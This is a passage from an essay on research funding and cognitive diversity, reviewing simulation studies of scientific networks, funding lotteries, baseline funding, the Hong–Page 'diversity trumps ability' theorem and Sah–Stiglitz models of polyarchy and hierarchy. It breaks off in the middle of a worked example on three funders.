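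The agents also copied more than people did. Even with random starting points, 86% of their later choices were close to one that a neighbor had just made, compared with 54% for the human players. Human players who copied more tended to earn more, but this connection was much weaker among the agents. By the end, nearly all the agents had gathered in one small area, while the people were still somewhat spread out.

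The experiment used one model and one set of instructions, and other models may behave differently. It shows that a network can do little to help members who all start with the same idea, as ten foundations relying on the same review article would. Slower networks gave the agents no advantage on the harder landscapes, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's prediction.

### Sharing data, averaging beliefs and giving verdicts

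Models also disagree because "communication" means different things in them. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad 2025) compared three meanings in one simulation. Ten researchers spent 100 rounds testing a true hypothesis, and each received one new piece of evidence per round. They could share the evidence itself, average their degree of belief with their neighbors', or report only whether they believed the hypothesis. A fourth group did not communicate.

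When researchers interpreted the evidence correctly, sharing it worked best, followed by averaging and then silence. When the evidence was weak and some researchers consistently read too much or too little into it, averaging worked best because the individual biases partly canceled. Sharing evidence then did worse than silence, because a researcher who misreads evidence becomes more certain of the wrong conclusion as more of it arrives.

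Exchanging verdicts was the worst method in both cases, and sometimes led the whole group to agree on the wrong answer, because researchers treated every verdict as fresh evidence even when it repeated an old one. Suppose ten funders each see one result a year from an approach that is better than its rival and gives good results 60% of the time, but tell one another only whether they believe in it. In the first year, each verdict reflects one result, and there is a 17% chance that at least six of the ten results are bad. Every funder then counts at least two more bad signs than good ones, so one good result the next year won't change anyone's mind. All ten report against the approach again, and each counts the other nine verdicts as new evidence. They will never recover, although most of the results they see are good. If they had shared their results instead, an average second year would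 have canceled a first year with six bad results.

This danger differs from Zollman's because the evidence keeps arriving whatever the researchers believe. That is also true in Hallgren and colleagues' experiments, but here the researchers let repeated opinions outweigh the evidence. Funders can avoid this problem without reducing contact by telling one another what they saw as well as what they concluded. If they disagree about how to read the results, they can also compare their probabilities.

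### When fewer links help

Limiting communication among researchers, or among the funders who choose their projects, is most likely to help under these conditions:

- One round of results says little about which approach is better, and the group is small or has no member who is confident in the less popular approach.
- People stop testing an approach as soon as it looks worse, and no funder has committed money to keep it going.
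- People mostly copy the best result they can see instead of combining their skills.
- Approaches take a long time to develop, and the best solution needs discoveries from more than one of them.
- The separate groups start in different directions and exchange results later.
- The field can afford to wait for a slower answer.

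## Simulated funders: peer review, lotteries and mixtures

Researchers in the network models choose from a fixed list of approaches, but a funder also wants the field to find new ones. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) introduced the epistemic landscape, a map of projects on which height represents value, to study this kind of search. Each landscape covers a research topic about as broad as the subject of a specialized conference, and its projects can differ in research question, instruments, methods of analysis or background theory.

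Weisberg and Muldoon used a grid of 10,201 points with two hills on otherwise worthless flat ground, where their simulated researchers start.

### Followers and mavericks

In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, ten mavericks, who prefer unvisited points, found both hilltops 99% of the time, in an average of 80 steps. Ten followers, who move toward the best nearby point a colleague has visited, never found both. A group of 400 followers explored 17% of the hills, and 400 mavericks explored 90%. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the group's share to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon attributed this partly to mavericks leading stuck followers to better ground. They recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks, because mavericks can't borrow their colleagues' techniques and equipment and so probably cost more. This recommendation depends on an assumption about costs, which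 the simulation doesn't include.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the program. A follower alone on flat ground stepped to a new point and back again, forever. Controls, a third type who ignore their colleagues, stood still on flat ground 98% of the time. After Alexander and colleagues repaired the code, 100 followers explored 23% of the hills alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them, so the whole gain from adding mavericks came from the mavericks' own exploring. Controls now beat both other types: 100 of them explored 74% of the hills in 500 steps, compared with 37% for 100 mavericks. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected that the original model implies that everyone should explore, which Thoma attributed to implausible assumptions. In Thoma's own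 model, a mixture of explorers and more conservative researchers does help, but only if researchers are flexible enough to move to new topics and know something about work unlike their own, as Thoma put it in a 2014 preprint.

### Copying something better instead of the best

Researchers can easily learn from colleagues on a landscape with two smooth hills, because moving toward a successful colleague also means moving uphill. Alexander and colleagues also tried landscapes with many peaks, where the value of one part of an approach depends on the other parts. For example, an instrument that helps one laboratory may be useless to another studying a different question. When neighboring points had unrelated values, researchers who adopted one another's improvements ended up no higher than researchers who worked alone.

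Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, studied landscapes between these extremes, with many peaks but some similarity between neighbors. An approach consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives 1,048,576 possible approaches. In most rounds, each of 100 researchers changes one choice and keeps the change if it improves the result. Every few rounds, researchers also look at their contacts' approaches. In one group they copy the best contact, and in the other they copy a contact picked at random from those doing better than they are.

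The group that copied at random settled more slowly but finished with higher scores. Suppose three approaches score 50, 60 and 70, and small improvements could raise them to 55, 90 and 75. If everyone copies the best, they all end up on the third approach, at 75. If the researchers on the first approach pick at random between the other two, some go to the second, and the group has a good chance of reaching 90.

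The difference was largest in densely connected groups, so Wu suggested this way of copying as an alternative to cutting links. It worked in every setting Wu tried, except some in which researchers copied every round. There it failed because researchers had no time to improve one approach before switching to another.

Wu also mixed the two kinds of researcher in one group. Those who copied the best scored higher early on and still shared in what the others discovered later. They were free riders, like the funders who wait for someone else to test approach B. Wu proposed that funding agencies coordinate so that some exploratory work always gets money.

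### A landscape with a funder

The researchers in these simulations can work on anything they like, but many real researchers can work only on what someone will fund. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* therefore adds a central funder. Its simulation addresses an old disagreement about peer review. Polanyi defended peer review because it keeps out implausible work, and accepted that it would lose some original projects. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued that losing an original project does more harm than occasionally funding a bad one, and proposed choosing grants at random.

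Each run covers 50 years and begins with a new landscape, with hills of random height and width at random places. There is one hill for every 100 possible projects and one researcher for every 200, so a landscape of 100 by 100 has 100 hills and 50 researchers. Each grant lasts between two and seven years and pays for one project, which always succeeds. When the grant ends, the researcher adds the project's value to the field's total and applies for a grant to do the most valuable of the projects next to the old one.

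New applicants also appear every year at random places. With 50 researchers, about ten grants end each year. Their holders compete with about forty newcomers for ten new grants, and anyone who doesn't get one leaves the field.

Avin let the value of projects change in three ways. A completed project's value drops to zero, because the same discovery isn't needed twice. If the project was worth at least 70% of the highest value on the landscape, it counts as a major discovery. A major discovery lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill of valuable projects at a random place. Avin's real example of a new avenue was Erwin Chargaff's work, which changed how much researchers valued an experiment by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase. This in turn affected the importance of James Watson and Francis Crick's work on DNA.

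The funder can judge only projects close to ones that someone has already started. In most runs it sees two steps in any direction, twice as far as a researcher can move between grants. Avin compared five rules for choosing among the applicants.

| Rule | Who gets the grants | Value produced on large landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | The applicants with the most valuable projects, wherever they are | Highest if only completed projects lose value; level with the lottery and the mixture if all three changes happen |
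| Peer review | The applicants with the most valuable projects among those the funder can see | Low |
| Lottery | Applicants picked at random | High |
| Renewal only | The researchers who already have grants | Low |
| Mixture | Half by peer review, half by lottery among projects the funder can't see | High |

No funder has perfect knowledge, so the rule that assumes it is only a benchmark. Yet it does not perform best when all three changes happen, because it picks the projects that are most valuable today. A grant takes years, and a neighbor's discovery may reduce a project's value before the researcher finishes.

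### Why the size of the landscape matters

*Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* used an earlier version of the model to compare a small landscape (50 by 50) with a large one (500 by 500). On the small one, peer review, renewing everyone's grant and the lottery produced similar amounts, with the lottery slightly behind because it did not use the results of earlier projects. Peer review did worse than renewal, probably because it sent researchers to the same few hills, where one person's breakthrough made everyone else's work less valuable.

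On the large landscape, the lottery did far better than peer review. New hills mostly appeared where the funder couldn't see them, so under peer review it didn't fund the researchers who wanted to work there.

In the later version, the choice of rule made a large difference on landscapes of at least 100 by 100, or 10,000 possible projects. Avin argued that a topic as broad as new cancer therapies has at least that many, though a very specialized topic has fewer. Because a landscape's size depends on how many different projects are possible, a field with few researchers can still have a large one.

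Avin's explanation was that exploring matters more when each researcher has more landscape to cover. The later simulations don't test this directly, because the number of researchers grew in proportion to the landscape. In the earlier version, larger landscapes had fewer researchers per project, so its comparison mixes the effect of landscape size with the effect of thinner coverage.

An invented example shows how a mixture of peer review and a lottery can outperform either alone. A funder makes ten grants a year and can see 20 projects worth 10 units each and many worth 2. Among the projects it cannot see, one in ten is worth 10 and the rest are worth 2. Each time a grant from the mixture's random half goes to a valuable project, the funder can see 20 more like it. For simplicity, peer review never discovers a new group of valuable projects in this example.

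| Rule | Total after 2 years | Average total after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 200 | 1,160 |
| Lottery | 56 | 1,400 |
| Mixture, half and half | 128 | about 3,180 |

Peer review uses up the good projects in two years. The lottery keeps finding new ones but doesn't follow them up, and takes 20 years to catch up with peer review. The mixture overtakes peer review in the fourth year, because its random half finds good projects for the other half to fund.

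The example also shows why the time horizon matters. Avin compared the totals after 50 years, and a funder can't infer from that comparison which rule would be ahead after five or ten.

### How far the funder can see

A funder that sees two steps around each project can judge 21 positions for every researcher it supports. With researchers placed at random, it can judge about 10% of the landscape at the start, so only about four of the forty newcomers in the first year have a chance under peer review. They compete with the ten researchers whose grants have just ended. That makes fourteen candidates for ten grants, so at least six grants must be renewals. Peer review becomes conservative here even though the funder has no preference for people it knows.

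If the funder can see five steps instead of two, it can judge about 38% of the landscape at the start, and about fifteen newcomers have a chance. Avin tested longer sight on a 150 by 150 landscape with all three kinds of change. The lottery produced more than peer review when the funder could see two or three steps, and the mixture still produced more than peer review at four or five steps.

Avin considered short sight realistic because reviewers mark down proposals that are very unlike existing work. But in the simulation a project is either fully visible or invisible, while real reviewers can make a rough guess about an unfamiliar proposal. The simulated reviewers also make no mistakes about the projects they can see, which favors peer review over the lottery, since the lottery doesn't use their judgments.

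Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, objected that few projects are so isolated that nobody can judge them. For example, George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied the link between genes and enzymes in a mold by growing it without certain nutrients. They chose vitamins that food companies wanted to measure, so people outside genetics had reasons to value the work. A panel from one discipline may miss such connections. Bedessem proposed letting all researchers, and possibly members of the public, list the projects they want funded, and then funding those listed most often.

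This proposal would increase the number of judges while keeping one budget and one shared decision. It could help the funder see more of the field if the voters knew about different parts of it, but if most of them had read the same papers, they would vote for the same projects. Bedessem also conceded that some rare subjects could disappear because too few people would see their value. The proposal comes with no simulation, so nobody can compare it with Avin's mixture on equal terms.

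### How much weight the lottery result can bear

Avin ran each rule only five times per setting, so the gap between two rules has to be about one and a half times the usual variation between runs before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The lottery's large lead over peer review on big landscapes is therefore more trustworthy than the small differences between the lottery and the mixture, or the exact distance at which peer review catches up. Wu ran each setting 1,000 times, which makes the corresponding margin about fourteen times smaller.

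The researchers in Avin's simulation are all equally skilled and don't improve with experience. About eight of every ten new grants in the lottery go to newcomers, so if newcomers got only half as much out of a project as experienced researchers, the lottery would lose about 40% of its output. Peer review would lose less because it renews more grants. Avin noted that continuous funding also preserves practical knowledge and equipment, and limited the results to funders that choose projects instead of people.

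The landscape also favors random selection, because with one hill for every 100 projects, roughly half of all projects lie within five steps of a hilltop. If nearly all unfamiliar proposals were worthless, as Polanyi feared, a funder using a lottery would have to pay for many more failures before finding anything good. The funder could reject the obviously worthless proposals before the draw, as some funders that use lotteries already do.

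Avin's peer reviewers rank the visible projects by value and ignore where other researchers are already working, so they may fund five people on the same hill. A single allocator that counted the people on each hill could avoid some of this duplication without using chance. Avin left such a rule for later work, and doubted that a real funder could measure variety well enough to apply it.

Funders often have to show results from individual grants, so Avin also compared how much those results varied. When only completed projects lost value, peer review protected better against very poor results than the lottery did. When discoveries also changed the rest of the landscape, that protection disappeared. The two rules that renewed the most grants (peer review and renewal only) also produced the least over 50 years, so a high renewal rate is weak evidence that a funder is choosing well.

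Avin warned against basing policy on one idealized model. One way to make a model more realistic is to take more of its settings from data. *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019) describes a landscape model of funding that does this with publication records and studies of peer review.

### A share for every researcher

Baseline funding, like a lottery, can support work that reviewers can't judge. It gives every researcher an equal share of the money without competition, much as a university might divide a block grant. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto 2023) compares lotteries with baseline funding on a 101-by-101 landscape with 20 researchers.

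In Sakamoto's model, a central agency distributes 50 units of money per round, and a unit pays for one project on average. The agency simulates peer review by giving part of the money to the five researchers who achieved the most in the previous round. It gives the rest either to five lottery winners or to all 20 researchers equally. Researchers who complete no work for two rounds in a row leave the field.

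Sakamoto thought that Avin's simulation replaced researchers too quickly, and that it was a mistake to place all newcomers at random, because most new researchers have trained in an existing laboratory. In Sakamoto's simulation, some newcomers come from other fields and start at a random place, while the rest start where a current researcher is working. The proportion of newcomers from other fields determined how useful the lottery was.

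When every newcomer came from outside, the lottery and baseline funding worked equally well. Each worked best when combined with competition that allocated 60% to 80% of the money. This agrees with Avin's result for the mixture.

When no newcomers came from outside, the lottery made results worse, and the field did best when all the money went to competition. Replacing the lottery with baseline funding, which divides money equally, improved results except over very short periods. The best proportion for competition was then 60% to 80% in the short run, but only 20% to 40% in the long run. When some but not all newcomers came from outside, baseline funding was clearly better than the lottery if the proportion from outside was below a fifth, and the lottery was slightly better if it was higher.

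Baseline funding helps because it gives researchers time to cross poor ground. Suppose that a researcher far from any hill never wins money through competition. Let $M$ be the money that the agency distributes without competition each round, $N$ the number of researchers and $W$ the number who receive an equal part of $M$. The chance that this researcher completes no project in a round is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{W}{N} + \frac{W}{N}\,e^{-M/W}$$

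Since researchers leave after two such rounds in a row, this one can expect to stay for

$$\tau = \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha^2}$$

rounds. If 60% of the budget is outside the competition, $M$ is 30. With five lottery winners, the researcher stays for 3.1 rounds on average. With 20 equal shares, the researcher stays for about 25 and completes an average of 1.5 projects per round, which may be enough to reach a hill. The lottery pays for the same number of projects across the field, but it removes most of the people who are far from a hill before they get anywhere. Unless outsiders replace them, the field loses its variety.

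This result depends partly on how quickly researchers have to leave. If they could go five rounds without completing a project, perhaps because a university paid their salaries, the same researcher would last about 13 rounds under the lottery. Sakamoto also assumed that a small share buys a proportionally small amount of research. When a project needs an expensive instrument, a twentieth of the money may buy nothing, so equal shares could waste it. Baseline funding therefore makes most sense where people can do useful work on small budgets.

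### One funder in every run

Avin and Sakamoto both varied the rule that a single funder follows, but not the number of funders. Their simulations show that a single funder can explore if it gives some money to work it can't judge, but not whether several independent funders would explore more or less than one.

Splitting the budget among several funders wouldn't necessarily change the outcome in Avin's simulation. If five funders all used peer review, read the same published results and took turns choosing from one pool of applicants, they would pick the same ten projects as a single funder. If one of the five instead held a lottery among unfamiliar projects, the result would be the same as if a single funder reserved a fifth of its grants for such a lottery.

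The outcome would differ if the funders kept their results private. In the field of 50 researchers, each of five funders would support ten and could judge only projects close to those of its own grantees, which would cover about 2% of the landscape at the start. On average, a funder could judge the proposals of fewer than one of the forty newcomers. Each funder would then renew nearly all its own grants, much like the renewal-only rule that did poorly in Avin's comparison. Independent funders who rely on peer review would therefore need to share their grantees' findings, even if they still make their own decisions.

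## Whether a varied group outperforms the ablest one

A funder that uses peer review also has to choose its reviewers and program officers. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that the obvious policy of hiring the people with the best individual records can produce a worse team than picking at random from the same candidates, because the best individuals tend to think alike. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability." By diversity they meant differences in how people represent and attack a problem, which may or may not go together with differences in age, sex or ethnicity.

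### Why the best searchers get stuck together

In Hong and Page's simulation, the possible solutions to a problem lie on a ring, and each has a value. Each searcher has a short list of step sizes. It tries them in order, moving clockwise whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none of its steps does. Its score is the average value it reaches over all starting points. In a team, the first searcher goes as far as it can and the next one continues from there. They keep taking turns until none of them can improve the solution.

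A ring of eight positions is small enough to search by hand:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 80 |

Suppose each searcher has two of the step sizes 1, 2 and 3. Order matters, so there are six possible searchers. The searcher "1 then 3" might start at position 2, which is worth 40. One step leads to a value of 10, so it stays. Three steps lead to position 5, worth 70, so it moves there. From position 5, the position one step away is worth less, but three steps lead to position 8, the best point on the ring. If the searcher starts at position 6, one step leads to a value of 50 and three steps lead around to position 1, worth 30. Both are worth less than position 6, so it stays there.

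| Searcher | Average value reached | Where it gets stuck below the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 then 3 | 77.5 | Position 6 |
| 3 then 1 | 75 | Position 6 |
| 2 then 3 | 70 | Positions 1 and 7 |
| 1 then 2 | 67.5 | Positions 2 and 5 |
| 2 then 1 | 67.5 | Positions 2 and 5 |
| 3 then 2 | 66.25 | Positions 1 and 7 |

The two best searchers use the same steps in a different order, so where one gets stuck, the other does too. As a team they average at most 77.5, which the better one averages alone.

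Two of the low scorers, "1 then 2" and "3 then 2", together have all three step sizes. From every position except the top, at least one of those steps leads to a higher value, so the pair always reaches 80. From position 2, for example, the first can't move, because the next two positions are worth only 10 and 20, but the second jumps three steps to position 5 and three more to the top. A pair picked at random has a four in five chance of having all three step sizes, and averages about 78.

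### The reported scores

Hong and Page used a ring of 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. Each searcher had three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which allowed 1,320 possible searchers. They compared a team of the best individuals with a random team of the same size, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

| Team size | Longest step | Team of the best individuals | Random team |
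|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random team's lead was smaller with twenty members, because a larger team of top scorers includes more kinds of searcher. The lead was larger when searchers could take longer steps, which gave the random team more variety to draw on.

In these trials, searchers picked at random were almost as able individually as the best ones. In one run that Hong and Page described in detail, the best of the 1,320 searchers scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Job candidates usually differ by more than that. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated this model and a related one in which solutions are strings of binary digits. They concluded that both are inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. In their view, diverse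 groups may sometimes do better, but these models don't reliably show when.

### The theorem and its conditions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain their simulation. It needs the following conditions:

- All searchers agree on the value of every solution, and exactly one solution is best.
- No searcher ever makes a solution worse, and a searcher that has stopped gains nothing by trying again.
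- No searcher reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every other solution, at least one searcher can move.
- One searcher has a higher average score than any other.

Suppose searchers are drawn at random, and the same one can be drawn more than once. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are team sizes at which a random team outperforms an equally large team of the best individuals from a larger random pool.

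In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson explained the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six searchers. Fifty throws have a 99.9% chance of including every face, so a random team of fifty almost certainly contains all six searchers, and one of them can always improve the solution until they reach the best solution. Ten thousand throws will include the best searcher far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that searcher and get stuck where one would. Thompson called the theorem trivial because its conclusion is little more than a restatement of its assumptions.

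The theorem was also false as first stated. If two solutions have the same value, searchers can move back and forth between them without improving anything, so the theorem needs the condition that no two solutions have equal values. This condition is easy to add, and the original simulation doesn't depend on it.

The copies are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the theorem to hiring. The small ring meets all the theorem's conditions, yet a team of the three best different searchers would include "2 then 3", have all three step sizes and always reach the top, so the random team couldn't beat it. The theorem's team of the best does worse than the random team only because all its members are copies of "1 then 3".

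Romaniega (2023) took this criticism further in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. Under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred copies of a brilliant mathematician would solve no more problems than one copy would, whereas real people would divide up the work. The same assumptions imply that the random team, once it is large enough, always finds the best solution and agrees on it unanimously, which no real committee does. Romaniega then replaced some of the assumptions, for example by ruling out copies, and proved a theorem of similar form in which ability beats diversity. Since either conclusion follows from suitable assumptions, a funder has to ask which assumptions fit its own panel rather than rely on a proof alone.

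The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson compared the question to choosing a relay team, where a coach should obviously pick the fastest runners. Hong and Page's work still supports the modest conclusion that, as a matter of logic, picking the ablest individuals need not be best for every task. They did not show which tasks it is best for.

### Randomness or coverage

Thompson also had two objections to the simulation. First, it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem can't explain it. On a ring of 2,000 points with steps of up to 20, there is about a 1% chance that the best point lies within reach of the second-best one. Otherwise, every searcher that lands on the second-best point is stuck there, however varied the group is.

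The second objection was that the random teams may have won because they were random. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. Thompson argued that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should do better still. Thompson built several teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

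That measure is flawed because it compares two lists of steps place by place. On the small ring, it counts "1 then 3" and "3 then 1" as completely different even though they get stuck at the same point. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to Thompson in 2019 that when diversity is measured in other ways, diverse teams are clearly stronger than random ones. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) uses one such measure, coverage, which is the share of all possible step sizes that a team's members have between them. Nine random searchers have about eleven of the twelve step sizes on average, while the nine best had only five in one of the paper's runs.

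Grim and colleagues then built teams to maximize coverage, and these significantly outperformed random teams. This is strong evidence against Thompson's explanation, at least within the simulation, because deliberately choosing the members improved performance. The result also means that a funder has to look for differences that add coverage. Two reviewers from different countries and disciplines add no coverage if they overlook the same problems.

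### When skill carries over to new problems

Grim and colleagues confirmed the original result. Over 1,000 rings, random teams of nine averaged 94.82 and teams of the best searchers averaged 92.53, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. But they objected to calling the best searchers experts. Expertise should carry over to new cases, so an expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's. The values on these rings are random, so a searcher that does well on one ring is mostly lucky. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the paper by Grim, Singer and colleagues, reports that searchers' scores on two such rings had a correlation of only 0.16.

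They then made the rings smoother so that skill could matter. They set random values at spaced points and drew straight lines between them, so that nearby solutions had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between those points. The correlation between scores on two rings was 0.89 at a factor of 1 and 0.98 at a factor of 4, because the same few steps now worked well on nearly every ring. At a factor of 3, every top searcher had a step of 1, which climbs a slope to its peak, and 85% had a step of 12, which can jump across a valley.

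Teams of the best individuals outperformed random teams once the smoothing factor passed 4. Their lead was small but consistent (0.760 against 0.756 at a factor of 6, on a scale from 0 to 1). At lower factors, random teams still won even though skill carried over from one ring to another. A funder therefore can't conclude that experts make the best team just because they have real skill, since their shared methods must also be adequate for the problem.

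Other changes restored the advantage of variety. At a smoothing factor of 8, random teams again outperformed teams of the best individuals when searchers could take steps of up to 24. They did so roughly whenever the longest available step was at least three times the smoothing factor. Random selection also worked better for larger teams, while choosing the best individuals worked better for smaller ones.

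How the team worked together also mattered, although Hong and Page had found no sign of this. Random teams gained a further advantage when the members all searched from the same point at once, instead of taking turns, and then all moved to the best solution anyone had found.

In their earlier version, Grim and colleagues also tested mixed teams of nine. When members took turns on rings with smoothing factors above 8, the best teams had seven or eight top scorers and one or two random members. When all members searched at once, three or four top scorers were enough, and mixed teams did better than all-expert or all-random teams at every level of smoothness. These results are more useful for hiring than a comparison of all-expert and all-random teams, since no funder has to choose between those extremes.

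### What a grant panel lacks

The searchers in Hong and Page's model all agree on which of two solutions is better, and each can hand a half-finished solution to the next, but grantmakers often can't do either.

A team loses much of the benefit of its variety if its members disagree about what each position is worth. On the small ring, the member using "1 then 2" gets stuck at position 2 and needs the member using "3 then 2" to reach position 5. If the second member misjudged position 5 as worth 35 instead of 70, that member would not move, and the team would stay at a value of 40. Reviewers regularly misjudge proposals in this way, and they may learn a proposal's true value only years later, if at all.

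People can also disagree because they want different things. In *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, Michelini and Osorio simulated 30 researchers who explored the same approaches but scored them by different standards. Researchers who shared only their current favorites, and only with two neighbors, got little from one another's exploration. When they instead told everyone about every approach they had tried, they sometimes found what they needed among those that others had rejected. With moderate disagreement, affecting about 30% of the elements they scored, they ended up more satisfied on average than researchers who all had the same standards.

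This result applies only partly to a panel. Michelini and Osorio measured how satisfied each researcher was with their own approach, and researchers could settle on different approaches. A panel with one budget has to agree on one list of grants. The result applies better to program officers who each have their own budget and could pass along the proposals they turn down.

Panel members can build on each other's partial solutions when they help to design a project. A biologist might suggest a better control group, and a statistician might then point out that the new design needs fewer animals. This is much harder when the panel can only accept or reject. With just two options, a searcher who can move from the worse one to the better one always finds the best solution, which violates the theorem's condition that no searcher always does. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic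 Democracy* (2015) discusses the theorem's limits for democratic decisions, which are often between two options.

Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases, but argues that this "baton-passing" is valuable far beyond the theorem's scope. Barrett thinks it can work even in bargaining between people with different values. They would presumably have to find changes they can all accept.

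### One panel that talks and one that votes

An invented example shows how much a group's performance depends on whether its members can pass on what they notice. Suppose every bad proposal has one fatal flaw, which is equally likely to be in its biology, its statistics or its practical plan. A funder can hire three leading biologists, who each catch 90% of biological flaws and 20% of the others. Or it can hire an ordinary biologist, a statistician and a laboratory manager, who each catch 80% of flaws in their own specialty and 10% of the others. Members miss flaws independently of one another.

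| Share of bad proposals caught | Three leading biologists | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| By one member alone | 43% | 33% |
| If one member who sees the flaw can convince the rest | 66% | 84% |
| If members vote without talking and two must see the flaw | 39% | 15% |

The mixed panel does far better when its members talk. When they only vote it does far worse, because the two members who don't understand a flaw outvote the one who does. A funder that appoints a varied panel and averages its scores may therefore learn less than it would from three similar experts. The example leaves out false alarms. If panel members accept every objection from a specialist whose claims they can't check, they will also reject good proposals.

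*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (2025) applies Hong and Page's question to a model of majority voting in which an opinion leader influences the other voters. Such a leader can greatly affect the group's accuracy. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time but all follow one of them, the group is also right 80% of the time. Five reviewers who are each right only 70% of the time but vote independently reach the right majority decision 84% of the time.

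How the funder organizes a discussion can also affect how well it goes. In *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation*, Berger, Singer and colleagues (2026) simulated people who each knew some of the reasons for and against a claim. In one arrangement, everyone talked together. In the other, people first talked in small groups, and then one representative for each group, supplied with strong reasons from its members, talked with the other representatives. Both took the same number of rounds.

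The representatives often did as well as the full meeting or better, especially when time was short, the problem was difficult or a few reasons were much stronger than the rest. They were no abler than anyone else. Part of their advantage came from the selection of strong reasons. Suppose five reasons have weights of −8, 5.2, −2, 0.8 and 0.23, with negative weights counting against the claim. The total is −3.77, and someone who hears only the two strongest reasons reaches the right conclusion. The second stage also gave people a fresh start after their opinions had hardened.

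A funder could copy this by splitting its reviewers into small groups that send their most important points, not their verdicts, to a final committee. But Berger and colleagues' simulated people all agree on which conclusion each reason supports and how strongly, while reviewers from rival schools of thought may disagree about both.

### Which team to hire

A team of the most expert grantmakers is better when their past success predicts future success and a few well-known methods are enough to judge most proposals. Its advantage is greater if the panel is small or members score proposals separately. A mixed team is better when proposals can fail in many different ways, the panel can discuss and revise them, and members recognize an improvement when a colleague suggests one. It should still include some of the most expert grantmakers. Grim and colleagues' mixed teams did well because they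 combined strong searchers with a few who had other steps to try.

In a preparadigmatic field, a grantmaker's good record may be mostly luck, like a high score on a random ring, so a panel loses less by passing over the people with the best records. However, panel members from different schools of thought may not agree on what would make a proposal better, so they can't easily build on one another's suggestions. Hong and Page recommended that firms hire people who see a problem in similar terms but solve it in different ways, because they can communicate more easily. For a grant panel, this would mean choosing people who want the same outcome but know different methods.

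One organization can have both kinds of team. A foundation could use a panel of specialists for its established program and a mixed team to design new programs, or add two outsiders to a panel of seven specialists. Colleagues in one office can also share unfinished ideas more easily than funders that see only each other's published decisions. The case for a varied team therefore supports hiring different people, which a single allocator can do as well as several independent ones.

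## How the number of funders changes what gets approved

A foundation makes one decision on each proposal, however varied its staff, and an applicant it rejects needs another funder to apply to. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the effect of adding a second decision-maker. The decision-makers in their model are firms and government bureaus that share the same goal but sometimes misjudge a project. The model can also describe funders, because it varies how many decision-makers can approve a project.

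### One yes or two

In the simplest version there are two deciders. In a polyarchy, either can approve a project alone, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. In a hierarchy, the first passes the projects it likes to the second, and a project needs both approvals. If each decider approves a project with probability $p$, independently of the other, the project goes ahead with probability

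$$\text{polyarchy: } p + (1-p)p = p(2-p) \qquad\qquad \text{hierarchy: } p^2$$

The polyarchy's figure is higher by $2p(1-p)$, for good and bad projects alike. It therefore misses fewer good projects and funds more bad ones.

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of projects are good and gain $x_1$ each, while the rest lose $x_2$. If a decider approves good projects with probability $p_1$ and bad ones with probability $p_2$, the polyarchy does better when

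$$\alpha\, x_1\, p_1(1-p_1) > (1-\alpha)\, x_2\, p_2(1-p_2)$$

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, explained this condition simply. The two systems treat a project differently only when the deciders disagree about it. A polyarchy funds all of these disputed projects and a hierarchy funds none, so the polyarchy is better if they are worth funding on average.

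With more deciders there are also rules in between. If a project needs at least $k$ approvals out of $n$, it goes ahead with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

A polyarchy funds a project if any one of its $n$ deciders approves it, while a hierarchy requires all $n$ to approve. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) showed that a simple majority is best if deciders are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and projects break even on average. The worse the pool of projects, the more approvals a committee should require.

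### Three funders and a hundred proposals

Suppose each funder accepts a good project with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If there are three independent funders and any one of them can fund a project alone, a good project goes unfunded only when all three reject it, which happens 6% of the time ($0.4^3$). The three therefore fund 94% of good projects, but also 49% of bad ones ($1 - 0.8^3$). If they instead decide by majority vote, they fund 65% of good projects and 10% of bad ones.

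To compare the rules in dollars, suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good and each good one is worth $10 million more than it costs. Funding a bad one loses the $1 million grant, and may lose more if the project does damage.

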